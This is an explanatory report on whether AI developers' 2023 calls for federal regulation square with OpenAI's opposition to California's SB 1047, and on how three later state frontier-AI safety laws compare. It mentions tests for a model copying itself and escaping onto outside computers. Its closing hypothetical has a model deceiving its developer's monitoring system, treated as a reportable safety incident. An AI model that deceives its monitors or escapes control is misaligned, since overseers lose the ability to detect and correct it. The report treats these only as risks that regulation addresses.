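# AI developers' reply that they wanted federal rules, not state laws

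## What had AI developers asked for before California acted?

In 2023 the heads of several leading American AI companies asked the US government to regulate their industry. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, told a Senate subcommittee that anyone building the most powerful AI models should need a license. A year later California's legislature took up SB 1047, a bill that would have placed safety duties on the companies training such models, and OpenAI opposed it. OpenAI (2024) wrote to the bill's sponsor that it had made clear that it supported federal regulation and did not want "a patchwork of state laws". The industry uses "patchwork" to mean many differing state laws that apply to one company at once.

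This answer, the federal-rules reply, is that a developer's calls for regulation were calls for federal law, so opposing a state bill does not contradict them. Other frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, have since given versions of it. Critics respond that Congress was not about to pass anything, and that a company willing to accept only federal rules was in practice accepting none. Judging between them requires knowing what the companies asked for in 2023 and a little about how American law divides power between the federal government and the states.

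### State law, federal law and preemption

Each US state can regulate business within its borders on almost any subject, and a company that sells nationwide has to obey the law of every state where it operates. Congress can also legislate on most commercial matters, and when a valid federal law conflicts with a state law, the Constitution gives priority to the federal one. When federal law displaces state law on the same subject, lawyers call it preemption. Congress can preempt state laws explicitly by listing in a statute the kinds it means to override. Courts can also infer preemption, for instance when a company could not obey both laws at once, or when Congress has regulated a field so fully that it leaves no room for state law.

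Generally, only a federal law can preempt state laws, so states are mostly free to act on a subject if Congress has passed no law on it.

When Congress does legislate, it can set either a floor or a ceiling for state laws. A federal floor is a minimum that states may exceed, as many do with the minimum wage. A federal ceiling forbids states to go further. For example, the federal government sets radiation safety standards for nuclear power plants, and states cannot impose stricter ones. A company that asks for "federal rules" could mean either a floor or a ceiling. Under a floor, California could still pass a tougher law.

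In the AI debate, a moratorium is a ban on making or enforcing state AI laws for a set time. Congress can impose one without passing federal rules to replace those laws. It did something similar in 1998, when it barred states from imposing new taxes on internet access for three years and created no federal tax instead. A developer who asks for a moratorium is therefore asking for federal action, but possibly action that places no duties on developers.

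### What SB 1047 would have done

State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill applied only to developers of the largest models, which the final text defined by computing power and a training cost of more than $100 million. An early draft, as described by the San Francisco public broadcaster KQED, would have required those developers to test their models for safety before release and tell the state about their testing and guardrails. The state attorney general could sue if a model caused "critical harm", which included help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. By August the bill also required written safety and security protocols and created a Board of Frontier Models within a state agency. It did not require developers to get the state's permission before releasing a model. Wiener told KQED that he would have loved a single federal law,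 but that Congress had not come close to passing one. The legislature approved the bill at the end of August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

### The requests of 2023

Defenders say the developers were consistent, which can mean two things. A company is consistent in venue if it always asks the same level of government to act. It is consistent in substance if it always asks for binding rules of about the same strength, whoever writes them. A company that asks Congress for mandatory licenses one year and voluntary standards the next is consistent only in venue. If it instead asks Congress for mandatory testing and then backs a state bill with similar tests, it is consistent only in substance. Developers who reply that they wanted federal rules are making a claim about venue, while much of the criticism concerns substance.

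The best-known request came on May 16, 2023, when Altman testified before the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. Hendrix (2023), in *Transcript*, published a rush transcript of the hearing. Altman's opening statement was fairly tentative: the US government "might consider" licensing and testing requirements for models above some threshold of capability. Under questioning he became more definite. Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana asked each witness for two or three concrete reforms, and Altman listed three:

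- A new agency would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities, and could take the license away.
- The government would set safety standards built on tests for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape onto outside computers. A model would have to pass specific tests before deployment.
- Independent experts, from neither the company nor the agency, would audit whether the model met the standards.

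Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether an agency should be able to put a company out of business by revoking its license. Altman said it clearly should.

Altman also set limits on the licensing idea. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that he meant it for when AI approached artificial general intelligence, or roughly human-level ability across most tasks, and not for the models of 2023. He said getting there might take a long time. When Senator Jon Ossoff asked where to draw the line, Altman said a threshold of computing power would be easiest, but he preferred one based on capabilities. His offhand examples were a model that can manipulate people's beliefs and one that could help create novel biological agents. He wanted lighter treatment for startups, researchers and open-source projects, and he warned that regulation could slow American industry enough for China to move ahead.

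Differing state rules on AI came up once, when Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a frequent critic of the industry, was arguing for an international agency. He said no company would want to train a separate model for each of some 190 countries, and added that Missouri and California might have different rules as well. Altman then said he wanted to "echo support" for Marcus's remarks. This was a year before SB 1047 reached its final votes. It's hard to tell whether Altman was also endorsing the point about states, because everything he added concerned other countries. He said the United States should lead, but that to be effective "we do need something global", and he cited the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities around the world. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) accordingly described his proposal as "a U.S. or global agency".

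The subcommittee's chairman, Senator Richard Blumenthal, closed by warning that, in his experience, many industries tell Congress they favor rules in general and then dislike every particular rule. But he thought the willingness he had heard that day was genuine. Five weeks later, Altman's tone was more guarded. In *Questions for the Record*, Altman (2023) began his written reply to Kennedy by pointing out that a wide range of existing laws already applied to AI, and said OpenAI looked forward to helping develop "a balanced approach".

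Six days after the hearing, Altman and his OpenAI co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), about future systems far more capable than any then in existence. They expected that the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for such systems. Any project above a threshold of capability or computing power would answer to an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. They also suggested an agreed limit on how fast the capabilities of the leading models could grow each year.

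The three founders suggested that companies would first adopt parts of the regime voluntarily, individual countries could then implement it, and the international body would come later. They said companies and open-source projects below a "significant capability threshold" should be free of burdensome mechanisms such as licenses and audits. They thought the risks of the systems of 2023 were comparable to those of other internet technologies.

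Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, endorsed Altman's call and described licensing in more detail in *Governing AI* (2023), a blueprint dated May 25. The blueprint divided regulation into three layers: applications, models and datacenters. For applications built on AI, such as a bank's lending software, Microsoft thought existing law would often be enough. For the most capable models, it wanted new law and a licensing regime run by a new agency. A developer seeking a license would have to give advance notice of large training runs, assess the model for dangerous capabilities, and put it through extensive testing by internal and outside experts, with several checkpoints along the way. Operators of datacenters hosting these models would also need licenses, with conditions on cybersecurity and physical security. Microsoft argued that society should not leave such issues to developers' "good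 judgment and self-restraint alone". The blueprint refers only to a new government agency, but Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, who wrote it, called for a US agency in a speech in Washington that day, as Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Calls for a New US Agency and Licensing for AI* (2023) reported.

Two months later, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, testified before the same subcommittee. Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, argued that within two or three years AI systems could greatly widen the range of people able to carry out a large-scale biological attack. He recommended that new models "have to pass a rigorous battery of safety tests" during development and before release. Seven companies, including Anthropic, had just promised the White House that they would do this kind of testing. Amodei wanted legislation to make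 the tests mandatory for all models and to require models to pass them before deployment. He also wanted frontier developers to be required to meet stringent cybersecurity standards. He suggested that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency in the Commerce Department, serve as the overseer.

Amodei wrote that strict standards might substantially slow AI development because AI systems were so hard to control, and that this slowdown "may be a necessary outcome".

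On the three points that matter most for the consistency defense, the four sets of requests compare as follows.

| Request | Who would regulate | Binding duties? | Role of US states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's testimony in Hendrix, May 16 | A new US agency, with some global standard as well | Yes, above a threshold: license, tests, outside audits | Only Marcus brought up differing state rules |
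| OpenAI on superintelligence, May 22 | An international authority, with individual countries acting earlier | Eventually, after a voluntary first step | No mention |
| Microsoft, May 25 | A new government agency | Yes: licenses for top models and their datacenters | None as AI regulators |
| Amodei, July 25 | NIST | Yes: tests that a model must pass before release | No mention |

IBM and Google asked for less than this, and neither proposed licensing. Christina Montgomery of IBM, who testified beside Altman, favored rules for particular high-risk uses of AI and told Graham that she did not think a new agency was needed. Google published a policy paper the same month that also stopped short of a new regulator, according to Fortune (2023), and relied on existing agencies to update their oversight of their own sectors.

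### How far the 2023 record supports the defense

The developers have a reasonable case that they wanted rules set above the state level. OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic all called for action by national or international bodies, and none asked a state to act. OpenAI had not promised to support a California bill before it opposed one in 2024.

Altman and Amodei's focus on federal rules is largely explained by the setting. They were telling senators what Congress should do, and Wiener introduced SB 1047 nine months after Altman's hearing. Proposing a federal agency to a Senate subcommittee doesn't imply that states should stay out. In the four sets of requests, no developer asked Congress to preempt state AI laws or specified whether the new federal rules should be a floor or a ceiling. The reply that developers wanted federal rules, not state laws, requires the further claim that federal rules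 should replace state ones. OpenAI made that claim about frontier models in its 2024 letter. The 2023 requests are compatible with that position, but equally compatible with a federal floor and stricter state laws above it.

OpenAI's position on superintelligence also fits a little awkwardly with this reply. In May 2023 its founders thought the problem would eventually need an international authority, but they were content for individual countries to go first. By the same reasoning, a state could go first while Congress decided what to do. OpenAI could answer that the cases differ because a national government has security agencies and diplomatic powers that no state has. But OpenAI would have to make that argument about competence separately, because it doesn't follow from having asked for federal rules.

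In their 2023 requests, Altman, Microsoft and Amodei each described a regime in which a developer could not lawfully release a sufficiently powerful model until it had met the government's conditions. SB 1047 was milder in this respect, since it left the decision to release with the company and relied on required precautions and the threat of a lawsuit. Altman's testimony therefore offers little support for the claim that OpenAI opposed the bill because it was stricter than what he had proposed.

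The company has a better argument about scope, though it has only some force. Altman and his co-founders wanted to reserve licenses and audits for systems much more capable than those of 2023, and a bill that took effect soon and set its threshold by computing power and cost might cover models they considered ordinary. But Altman had told Ossoff that a computing threshold was the easiest way to draw the line, even if he preferred another. He had also said that a model's ability to help create new biological agents would be a good trigger for licensing, and that danger is among the harms SB 1047 addressed.

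The requests may also have been self-interested. Marcus warned the senators that heavy rules can keep out small competitors while large companies carry on, and Altman had just named the burden on smaller firms as a danger too. A license that only a few rich companies can obtain may suit those companies. Whatever their motives, they asked for mandatory tests before release, outside scrutiny, and a regulator able to refuse. By May 2025, Altman was back before the Senate asking for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", Fortune (2025) reported.

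## What did OpenAI's 2024 letter argue, and how was it answered?

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, signed the company's letter against SB 1047 on August 21, 2024. He addressed it to Wiener and sent copies to Newsom and the Assembly. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) reported that the state Senate had passed the bill 32–1 in May. An Assembly committee had approved an amended version the week before the letter, and the full Assembly had ten days left to vote.

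In the letter, Kwon wrote that OpenAI supported the intent behind some of the bill's provisions, especially the aim that companies develop and deploy frontier systems safely. He objected to California pursuing that aim by itself.

### Kwon's arguments

Kwon gave the most space to national security. He argued that the federal government should manage risks such as chemical, biological and nuclear attacks. He named the White House science office, the National Security Council, the defense and intelligence agencies, and the Commerce Department, which had recently set up the US AI Safety Institute to test models. These agencies, he wrote, could handle a crisis and its international side. His argument is about which level of government has the knowledge, so it doesn't depend on anything OpenAI asked for in 2023.

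Kwon added that expertise in AI risk is scarce, and that states competing with the federal government for the same people would weaken protection overall. He did not estimate how many people California would need. The governor and legislature would have appointed the nine members of the bill's Board of Frontier Models, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, and the agency that housed the board would also have needed technical staff. But Anthropic (2024) pointed out, in a letter to Newsom dated the same day as Kwon's, that the federal AI Safety Institute would probably publish guidance on national security risks, which California could use in its own regulations.

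Kwon made the patchwork argument in only one sentence, saying that federal policies, unlike a patchwork of state laws, would foster innovation and help the United States lead in setting global standards. He didn't name another state's law or any two duties that a developer couldn't meet together. No other state had yet enacted a safety law for frontier models, so the patchwork was still a prediction. He also thought a clear federal framework would help the country stay ahead of China. Decisions about releasing powerful models openly, for instance, affect export controls and investment rules, which the federal government sets.

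Kwon then warned that the bill would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. He quoted Representative Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat from San Jose, who saw a real risk that companies would incorporate elsewhere or "simply not release models in California".

Kwon closed by arguing that the telephone and the internet "are primarily regulated by the federal government" and that AI should be too. States have regulated both, however. State commissions regulated local telephone service for most of the twentieth century, while federal regulators handled calls between states. In 2018, California passed a data privacy law and a net neutrality law, which stops internet providers from blocking or slowing particular websites. Wiener wrote the net neutrality bill, and Nancy Pelosi, then the leader of the House Democrats, praised him for it in *Pelosi Remarks at Press Conference in Support of California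 Senate Bill* (2018). Kwon's "primarily" is defensible, but the precedent also allows for state action where federal rules are missing.

Kwon did leave some subjects to the states. He suggested that they write targeted policies on bias in hiring and on deepfakes, and that they help build infrastructure such as data centers and power plants. He wrote that OpenAI was ready to work with state lawmakers on laws of this kind. Later that month, OpenAI backed one such bill, California's AB 3211, on labeling AI-generated content.

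This concession narrows the patchwork argument. If every state wrote its own rules on AI in hiring, a company selling hiring software nationwide would face dozens of different laws, and Kwon was apparently willing to accept that. His case for uniform rules on frontier models therefore has to rest on national security and competition with other countries, because the burden of obeying several laws at once isn't enough on its own to justify them.

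Kwon clearly wanted states to stay out of frontier safety, but he did not ask Congress to preempt state AI laws. He also did not list any duties that a federal law should place on OpenAI, and his letter omits the licenses and compulsory tests that Altman had proposed to the Senate fifteen months earlier.

### The federal measures OpenAI offered instead

Kwon pointed to federal activity that he found encouraging: AI companies' July 2023 commitments to the White House, President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, and three bills in Congress that OpenAI had endorsed. He presented the bills as examples of "a series of bills to regulate frontier AI models", though none of the three would have regulated a frontier model.

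| Federal measure | What it did or would have done | Binding safety duty on frontier developers? | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitments (July 2023) | Companies promised to test their models for dangerous capabilities, among other things | No | They stayed voluntary |
| Executive order (October 2023) | Directed federal agencies on AI and made developers of the largest models report to the government | A duty to report, but none to take precautions | President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025 |
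| Future of AI Innovation Act (S. 4178) | Would have given the AI Safety Institute a basis in law and had it develop voluntary standards | No | Lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025 |
| CREATE AI Act | Would have given researchers access to shared computing power and data | No | Lapsed at the same time |
| NSF AI Education Act | Would have funded AI scholarships and training through the National Science Foundation | No | Lapsed at the same time |

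The executive order came closest to a binding rule. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense, to require reports from companies training models with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold SB 1047 also used. The companies had to tell the government about their training runs, security measures and safety test results, but they did not have to fix problems the tests found or hold a model back.

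Kwon wrote that OpenAI had "signed on" to the executive order and that it included a series of voluntary commitments. Companies don't sign executive orders, which are instructions from the president, and they had made the voluntary commitments separately, three months earlier. The order was the only measure on the letter's list that had a mandatory part, but the letter presents it as voluntary.

Any later president could also cancel the order. The Republican Party promised to do so in its July 2024 platform, and The Markup reported that Wiener was already citing this promise as a reason to pass his bill. Trump canceled the order on his first day back in office. After that, none of the measures Kwon had named placed a safety duty on a frontier developer.

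OpenAI can reasonably defend its support for S. 4178 by arguing that nobody can write good compulsory tests until someone has worked out how to measure dangerous capabilities, which was the AI Safety Institute's job. That argument supports funding the institute, but it gives no reason to think that binding federal rules were on the way, and S. 4178 set no date or procedure for making the standards compulsory. The institute survived without the bill, and the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025.

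### Wiener's reply

Wiener answered the same day in a press release. He said Kwon's letter "doesn't criticize a single provision of the bill" and argues only that the issue belongs to Congress, according to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*.

Taken literally, Wiener's claim is wrong. Kwon specifically objected to two parts of the bill, the enforcement powers of the state attorney general and the creation of the Board of Frontier Models. He also said the required safety and security protocols had national security implications. But his objection to all three was that a state would be in charge. He did not write that the protocols would be too costly, that the attorney general could sue too early, or that the board would have too much power. Wiener would have been right to say that Kwon had not called any of the bill's duties on developers unreasonable.

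Wiener said that OpenAI acknowledged the bill's core provisions as "reasonable and implementable", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). Kwon had written only that OpenAI supported the intent behind some of those provisions.

Wiener repeated that he would prefer a federal law but doubted Congress would pass one. He added that if California had followed OpenAI's argument, it would never have passed its data privacy law, and Californians would have no protection for their data.

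Wiener (2024) had already made this case at more length ten days earlier in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, which replied to Lofgren's criticisms. He wrote that, apart from its ban on TikTok, Congress had passed no major technology law "since computers used floppy disks to share data". California had stepped in on privacy, social media and net neutrality because Congress had not. He argued that lawmakers would never legislate if they insisted on waiting until safety standards were completely clear.

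This is Wiener's strongest point against the letter. Kwon was asking California to leave frontier safety to Washington, so it mattered whether Washington was about to act, and three bills, none of which imposed a safety duty, were weak evidence that it was. But the point doesn't answer everything Kwon wrote. If a state lacks the knowledge to regulate bioweapon risks well, it still lacks that knowledge when Congress does nothing. Wiener answered that compulsory testing by the companies would strengthen national security. He had also told Lofgren that the bill referred developers to federal standards and industry best practice, so California would not have had to work out the science by itself. He said less about competition for experts.

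Wiener called the warning about companies leaving illogical, because SB 1047 applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever it was based. A developer could avoid the bill only by giving up what he described to Lofgren as the world's fifth largest economy. That is a good answer to the fear that companies would move their headquarters, but not to Lofgren's other worry, which Kwon had also quoted, that companies might keep some models out of the state. Withholding models would have been expensive but possible. Lofgren cited Meta's recent decision not to release its advanced multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in Europe because of the rules there.

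Wiener also said the bill required the large labs to do only "what they've already committed to doing", which was to test their models for catastrophic risk. Kwon had cited these voluntary commitments as a sign that safety was already being addressed, but if OpenAI was keeping them, a legal duty to run the same tests should have added little to its work. Wiener had told legislators that a promise was not enough because nobody knew who would run these companies in five years or what profit pressures they would face.

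Still, Wiener was understating what his bill would do. The commitments companies had made to the White House carried no penalties. SB 1047 added compulsory audits, whistleblower protections, deadlines for reporting incidents, and lawsuits by the attorney general. A company could keep all its commitments and still have good reason to worry about these requirements.

### What the other developers objected to

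Anthropic took nearly the opposite approach to OpenAI. In a letter of July 23 to the Assembly Appropriations Committee, Anthropic (2024) said it would not support the bill as it stood but would do so if the legislature made a long list of changes. Almost all of its objections concerned the bill's content:

- The state could sue a company for large penalties over an inadequate safety plan even if no harm had occurred. Anthropic thought this unwise when nobody yet knew which safety practices worked.
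- A new Frontier Model Division would have had broad, vague powers and no experience of building frontier models.
- Some sections had little to do with catastrophic risk, such as rules on uniform pricing for computing power.

Anthropic wanted each developer to publish a safety plan of its own design and be honest about it. A developer whose plan fell short of best practice would share liability if that shortfall contributed to a catastrophe. Anthropic's letter contains no general argument that Congress should act instead of California, though the company did prefer that military and intelligence uses of AI be debated at the federal level.

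Wiener accepted many of these changes in mid-August. He dropped the separate division, gave some of its functions to an existing state agency, and removed the threat of perjury charges. Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill* reported that he also limited the attorney general's power to sue before harm occurred, mainly to cases of imminent threat. In its August 21 letter, Anthropic placed the result halfway between the original bill and its own version. Amodei now thought the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he wasn't certain, and thought a company like his could manage the cost of compliance.

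Amodei agreed that in theory the federal government might be the best place to deal with risks that touch on national security. But he expected serious misuse of AI to become possible in as little as one to three years, and he was concerned that Congress would not act by then. OpenAI and Anthropic thus told California officials on the same day that federal rules would be preferable in principle, but only OpenAI concluded that the state should leave regulation to the federal government. Anthropic thought it probably should not. They disagreed largely because they had different expectations of Congress, and Kwon's letter gives no timetable for federal action.

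Wiener could rewrite a penalty or remove an agency from the bill to win Anthropic over, but no amendment would have met Kwon's main objection, which was that the rules should be federal.

Google and Meta also opposed the bill. The passages journalists quoted from their letters are about the bill's content and economic effects. Google warned that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment", according to The Markup. In June, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, wrote to Wiener that the bill was "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" and complained of "unrealistic obligations" on companies that, like Meta, released their models openly, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Sherman wrote before the August amendments, which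 removed some of what the industry disliked.

A coalition led by California's chamber of commerce made the federal argument in March, five months before Kwon's letter for OpenAI. It told a state Senate committee that AI safety was an issue "appropriately being addressed at the federal level", and that the bill would add confusion to rules that were already fragmenting (CalChamber, 2024). In August, CCIA (2024), a technology trade association whose members include Google and Meta, published a second coalition letter, which also cited the White House commitments. Large developers could leave the federal argument to their trade groups and use their own letters for more specific complaints. OpenAI was unusual in making it the main argument of a letter under its own name.

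### The members of Congress who opposed the bill

Kwon wrote that OpenAI was joining members of California's congressional delegation in opposing SB 1047. These members were Democrats who might have been expected to write the federal law he wanted, so their opposition to the bill made his argument more credible.

Their first objections, however, were to the bill's content rather than about federal authority. Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote to Wiener on August 7, and her letter deals almost entirely with the content (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She thought the science of AI safety was too immature to support legal duties. She also objected that the bill relied on federal guidance that did not yet exist and neglected present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes. She feared that developers would stop releasing open models if they were liable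 for what others did with them. She asked the legislature to set the bill aside for further study, but did not ask it to wait for Congress.

Eight California Democrats, including Lofgren, Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna, wrote to Newsom on August 15 asking him to veto the bill if it reached him. They repeated that methods for understanding AI risks were "still in their infancy" (Roll Call, *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill*, 2024). They also said the bill posed unnecessary risks to the state's economy with little benefit to public safety.

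Four days later, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote to the speaker of the Assembly that they had often defended California's laws from federal preemption, including its privacy laws and its special powers over air pollution. But they argued that state legislatures should sometimes defer to federal efforts because the federal interest is substantial, and that SB 1047 was such a case. They gave more specific reasons than Kwon had. They said California could not stop someone from publishing a modified open model in another state, where Californians could then download it. They also argued that federal control of the physical tools needed to make biological or chemical weapons was a better defense against them, and that only the federal government could negotiate with other countries.

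Open models do limit what state law can achieve, although federal law has a similar gap, since Americans can download models published abroad. The call for deference is weaker, because Lofgren and Eshoo wrote that Congress was proceeding to "formulate a regulatory scheme for AI" but named no pending bill that would have put safety duties on developers.

Pelosi was more open about the fact that Congress had not yet decided whether to set rules, or which ones. In a statement of August 16, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *Pelosi Statement in Opposition to California Senate Bill 1047*, she called Wiener's bill "well-intentioned but ill informed" and described the work of a bipartisan House task force on AI. She wrote that its review was coming down to "if and what standards and guardrails should Congress legislate". The youth group Encode Justice, a co-sponsor of SB 1047, replied to the House Democrats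 in *Setting the Record Straight* that they should not impede people already working on solutions, and urged them to withdraw their request for a veto.

### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed the bill, as OpenAI had asked, but he did not adopt its reasoning and raised two problems that Kwon had not. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to the bill's cost and computing thresholds. He thought smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to large models even when people used them for basic tasks, whether or not the setting was risky.

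On whether to wait for Washington, Newsom was closer to Wiener. He disagreed with anyone who thought California had no role in regulating AI's potential national security implications. "A California-only approach may well be warranted," he wrote, "especially absent federal action by Congress", provided it rested on evidence and science. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not afford to wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he wanted clear and enforceable consequences for bad actors. His message doesn't mention a patchwork of state laws. Like Kwon, he cited the AI Safety Institute's work with approval, but as a source of evidence for policymakers rather than a reason for California to stay out.

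The federal argument may have influenced Governor Newsom more than he said. He had received the letters from OpenAI and the House Democrats, and a governor has political reasons to choose his words carefully when he vetoes a bill passed by his own party's legislators. But the reasons he gave concerned this particular bill and left room for another state law.

Lofgren welcomed the veto the same day. In the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), she said the issue belonged at the federal level and that Congress and the administration were "both moving on AI governance". Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, then wrote to Pelosi and other members of Congress who had asked for the veto. The group urged them to pass national AI legislation, including whistleblower protections like those in the bill they had helped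 to defeat, according to MacKenzie's *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto*.

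## How far do state frontier AI laws conflict?

Since Kwon warned of a patchwork of state laws in 2024, three states have enacted safety laws for frontier models. California passed SB 53 in September 2025, New York followed with the RAISE Act that December, and Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. Readers can now compare the laws to see whether one developer could obey all three.

The word "patchwork" covers several burdens. At worst, obeying one state's law means breaking another's. Laws can also differ in strictness, in which case a company that follows the strictest has usually satisfied the rest. Or they can repeat each other, so the company files much the same report several times.

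### What the bill counts measure

In early 2025, developers pressing for federal rules cited a count of 781 pending state AI bills. By September, states had proposed more than 1,000 that year, according to *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025). Perault and Ramaswamy were writing for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups.

Totals like these usually come from legislative trackers, which collect bills on almost anything to do with AI. The trade association CCIA published a survey of state bills in December 2026. *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026) lists the survey's subjects as safety guardrails, chatbots, children's online safety, digital watermarks and digital replicas of real people. Of these, only safety guardrails have much to do with frontier safety. Most bills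 also fail. Perault and Ramaswamy count a little over 100 AI laws that states enacted in 2024.

Of the bills that states considered in 2025, two became frontier safety laws that year, SB 53 and the RAISE Act. OpenAI also has to obey other state AI laws because it sells a chatbot and an image generator. But Kwon's letter had left several of those subjects to the states, so counting those laws does little to show whether states should stay out of frontier safety.

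The frontier laws also bind very few companies. Bloomberg Government's *New York's RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* describes them as a handful, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies, used outside estimates of computing power from May 2026 and found only three models above the laws' threshold, from xAI and OpenAI. Developers seldom publish these figures, so the true number could well be higher.

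### Three laws on one template

SB 53 applies to any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). Most of its duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework, which explains how it tests for catastrophic risks and what it does about them. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model and, about every three months, send the state a summary of the risks from models it uses internally.

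New York's RAISE Act was originally quite different from California's law. According to CSIS, the version that the legislature passed in June 2025 defined the models it covered partly by training cost and had a separate category for models distilled from larger ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it only after legislators agreed to amend it. *The new frontier*, from IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, describes the amendment as bringing New York "neatly into alignment with California". Carnegie Endowment (2026) likewise treats the RAISE Act as an exception to the feared patchwork of state laws.

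Lawyers disagreed about what Illinois had added. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) called SB 315 the third law to use "the same core regulatory template". Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, thought it added to "an emerging patchwork". Writing in the same month, both firms singled out the law's main new requirement, a yearly audit by an independent third party.

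| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers with a model above 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | Same | Same |
| Published safety framework | Required | Required | Required |
| Deadline to report a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
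| Independent audit | Optional | Optional | Yearly from 2028 |
| Company disclosure filing | None | Every two years, with a share of the state's costs | Yearly, with a share of the state's costs |
| Whistleblower protections | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Main enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
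| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, with some duties from 2028 |

According to CSIS, Illinois has a 15-day reporting deadline, like California's. But *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026), the Illinois Senate Republicans' summary of the signed law, gives the deadline as 72 hours, as does the text the state Senate passed. The yearly filing in Illinois also comes from that Senate text.

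California's law took effect on schedule, according to Center Forward (2026). The other two had not taken effect as of early December 2026, so developers do not yet have to comply with more than one of these laws.

The three states' laws agree so closely partly because none of them specifies how safe a model must be. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* objects that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate. Each state requires the developer to write its own safety framework and follow it. Because the developer chooses the safety measures, the states are unlikely to demand contradictory ones.

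*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's report for the American Enterprise Institute, is more favorable to this approach. Bailey thinks requiring transparency is the right place to start because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. The institute generally favors free markets, and other scholars there have criticized state AI laws, so his approval carries some weight. CSIS found that the heavier state proposals had failed, while those that matched what developers already did had become law.

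### One incident in three states

Suppose a developer with several billion dollars in revenue offers a model in California, Illinois, and New York. On the morning of Monday, March 6, 2028, its engineers find that the model has been deceiving the company's monitoring system during ordinary internal work, in a way that clearly raises the risk of a catastrophe. Nobody is in immediate danger. California and Illinois define a "critical safety incident" in nearly identical words, and both definitions cover this kind of deception. New York's definitions closely match theirs.

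Illinois requires the developer to file its first report within 72 hours of having enough facts to reasonably believe an incident has occurred. The developer must therefore report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general by Thursday morning. New York also allows 72 hours, for a report to a new office in its Department of Financial Services. The developer has until March 21 to tell California's Office of Emergency Services, but it has no reason to wait.

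The developer should be able to send the same report to all four offices by Thursday and file corrections as it learns more. California and Illinois both require the date, the reasons the event counts as a critical safety incident, and a short, plain description. Their reporting forms must also record whether the incident involved internal use of the model.

After a developer reports an incident, the three states do not require three different investigations. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) criticizes the state laws for not specifying what investigation should follow a report or what evidence the developer must keep. If the developer makes a material change to its safety framework because of the incident, California and Illinois both give it 30 days to publish the new version and explain the change. One web page can satisfy both. The developer can also send both states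 the same regular summaries of risk from internal use.

**The separate work.** Some duties do need their own staff time:

- In Illinois, an independent auditor has to check the company's compliance every year. Under Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as the Senate passed it, the auditor gets access to unredacted documents, and the company must publish a redacted report within 30 days of receiving it.
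- New York requires a disclosure statement naming the company's owners and contacts, with renewal every two years and a fine of $1,000 for each day it is missing, as Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* sets out. Illinois copied most of this wording but wants a renewal every year.
- California and Illinois employees who work on these risks must receive notice of their whistleblower rights.

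No requirement on this list prevents a developer from obeying another state's law. The developer can meet the shortest deadline, hire the auditor that Illinois requires, and file some similar forms twice. The bigger disadvantage is that three states can penalize the same mistake. If the company failed to report the incident at all, three attorneys general could each sue it for up to $1 million. The maximum total of $3 million would be 0.6 percent of annual revenue for a company just over the $500 million revenue threshold.

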